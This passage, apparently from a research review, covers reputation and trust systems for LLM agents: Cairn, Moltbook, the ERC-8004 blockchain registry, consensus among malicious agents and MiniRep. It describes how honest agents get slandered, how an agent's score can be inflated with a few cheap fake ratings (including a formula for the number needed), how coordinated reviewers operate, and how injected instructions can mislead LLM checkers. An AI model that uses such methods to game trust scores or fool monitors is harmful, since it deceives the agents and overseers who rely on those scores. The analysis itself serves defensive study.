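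F1 measures how well the system identifies liars, not how often agents use them, so the strict filter may still protect agents in the short term. To keep the evidence current, agents could occasionally give low-rated partners tasks in which a wrong answer does little harm. Highly rated agents need some checking too. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) points out that trust reduces the effort spent on monitoring, but less monitoring gives an agent that turns bad more time before anyone notices.

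Cairn's scores fail when honest raters lose their majority. An honest agent's average rating is 0.6 if 60% of ratings come from honest agents and the rest from slanderers, but it falls to 0.4 if only 40% are honest, which makes the agent look untrustworthy. In the simulations, the system made almost no false accusations while slanderers were a small minority, but it accused nearly every honest agent as slanderers approached half of the agents. Cairn's formula doesn't account for a rater's own record. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a separate Beta score for each agent's honesty as a rater, in line with Jøsang's distinction between trust in a peer's work and trust in its advice.

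The evidence from real use is more limited. Cairn's records held 933 ratings of 218 tools and data sources. When Chard and colleagues searched these records by task description, the correct entry appeared in the top five results 34% of the time if most of its ratings were bad, and 72% of the time otherwise. Agents therefore shouldn't assume that a tool is safe just because a search returns no warning.

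They also studied 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but there a language model rated the agents' comments, rather than other agents. Its ratings had almost no correlation with the upvotes the agents received (r = 0.03), so popularity was a poor indicator of quality as the model judged it. A second model's ratings agreed closely with the first's (r = 0.85), which shows that the ratings are consistent, but both models may make the same mistakes.

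### ERC-8004: a public registry of ratings

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for listing and rating AI agents on blockchains, which are public ledgers that anyone can write to for a fee. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration and rating on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 to 13 May, a total of 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 ratings. Few agents appeared to be working services. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description listing at least one service.

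| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a transaction or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

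Xiong and colleagues conclude that the registry meets none of four conditions for a trustworthy score:

- **Ratings should be comparable.** The same field holds scores out of 5, scores out of 100, yes-or-no answers and even revenue in dollars.
- **A few raters shouldn't control the result.** The registry calculates a plain average and allows almost any number. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce its score to 0.
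- **Ratings should reflect real interactions.** Anyone except an agent's owner or operator can rate it without having used it. Only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever made the type of payment that agents use to pay one another.
- **Manipulation should cost more than it gains.** On Base, the median agent had received $0.70 in payments, about 259 times the cost of a rating.

Capping each rating at 100 would prevent the extreme attack but not a cheap one. An agent with n ratings averaging m needs n(T − m)/(100 − T) perfect ratings, rounded up, to raise its average to T. For example, an agent with ten ratings averaging 85 needs five perfect ratings to reach 90, which would cost about 1.4 cents on Base, and the median agent needs only one.

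The flag for coordinated reviewers is indirect evidence because it only marks reviewers whose accounts received their first money, directly or through other accounts, from the same source. A company could fund accounts for many independent customers, so some flagged reviewers may be genuine. The measurements also don't show whether anyone lost money because of a false rating.

The standard's designers didn't intend the plain average to serve as a trust score. They warn about fake reviewers and expect other services to filter the ratings. Xiong and colleagues found that the reviewer reputation systems needed for this didn't yet exist, and they recommend using medians, requiring proof of payment and limiting the influence of accounts with the same funder. Proof of payment alone wouldn't stop an attacker from paying its own agent and getting most of the money back. *AgentValve* (2026) instead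 limits a group's total influence by how much honest agents outside the group trust it, so adding fake members doesn't increase the total.

Raters or agents could also put down a deposit that they lose if they cheat. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can cheat once and start again with a poor or empty record. Reputation deters it only if the lost future business plus the cost of starting again exceeds the immediate gain. A deposit makes cheating less attractive but can also make honest work more expensive.

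### Which earlier proofs apply?

The impossibility results carry over most directly to AI agents. Dolev's limit applies to agents whose only evidence is one another's messages, and Douceur's result on fake identities applies to open registries. Blanchard and colleagues' proof that one attacker can control a weighted sum also explains why a single rating can set an agent's average in ERC-8004.

Proofs that agents reach agreement assume that legitimate agents follow a fixed rule, which language models may not do. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), language models tried to agree on a number, and a single malicious agent made success rates collapse. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) reports failures even when fewer than a third of the agents were malicious. Adding filters similar to W-MSR restored agreement when all agents could communicate directly. The classical theorems can therefore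 apply if an ordinary program filters and averages the agents' numbers, but they don't cover a choice between two written plans.

Zeng's proof doesn't apply to open-ended tasks, because they have no nominal model that predicts the correct answer. Zeno's idea of testing contributions on trusted examples is more useful. A client could include a few questions whose answers it already knows, though Zeno's convergence bound covers only model training.

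The theorems on stochastic trust could apply if a checker's verdict served as the trust observation α. The verdicts would have to be right on average for every agent, their errors would have to be sufficiently independent, and attackers would have to have no influence over them. These conditions are hard to meet when the checker is a language model, because it may make the same mistake about an agent every time, and attackers write the text it reads and can include instructions meant to mislead it. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) looks for evidence in the receiving model's attention patterns, which show how strongly it relates different parts of a text. Detection rates stayed above 70% even when three of four agents were malicious, but attackers still write the text that produces these patterns.

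The Beta formula needs only a record of good and bad outcomes, but an AI agent's past record may not predict its performance on a different task. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared ways of combining ten agents' answers to the same questions in *MiniRep*. On competition mathematics without attackers, none of the four older reputation methods they tested, including the Beta score, did better than a majority vote. MiniRep combines past reputation with a check of the current answer and limits the influence of agents that run on the same model. With up to three malicious agents, its accuracy was 62.0%, compared with 54.4% for the Beta score, the best of the other methods. On programming tasks, its advantage over the best alternative was only 0.2 percentage points.
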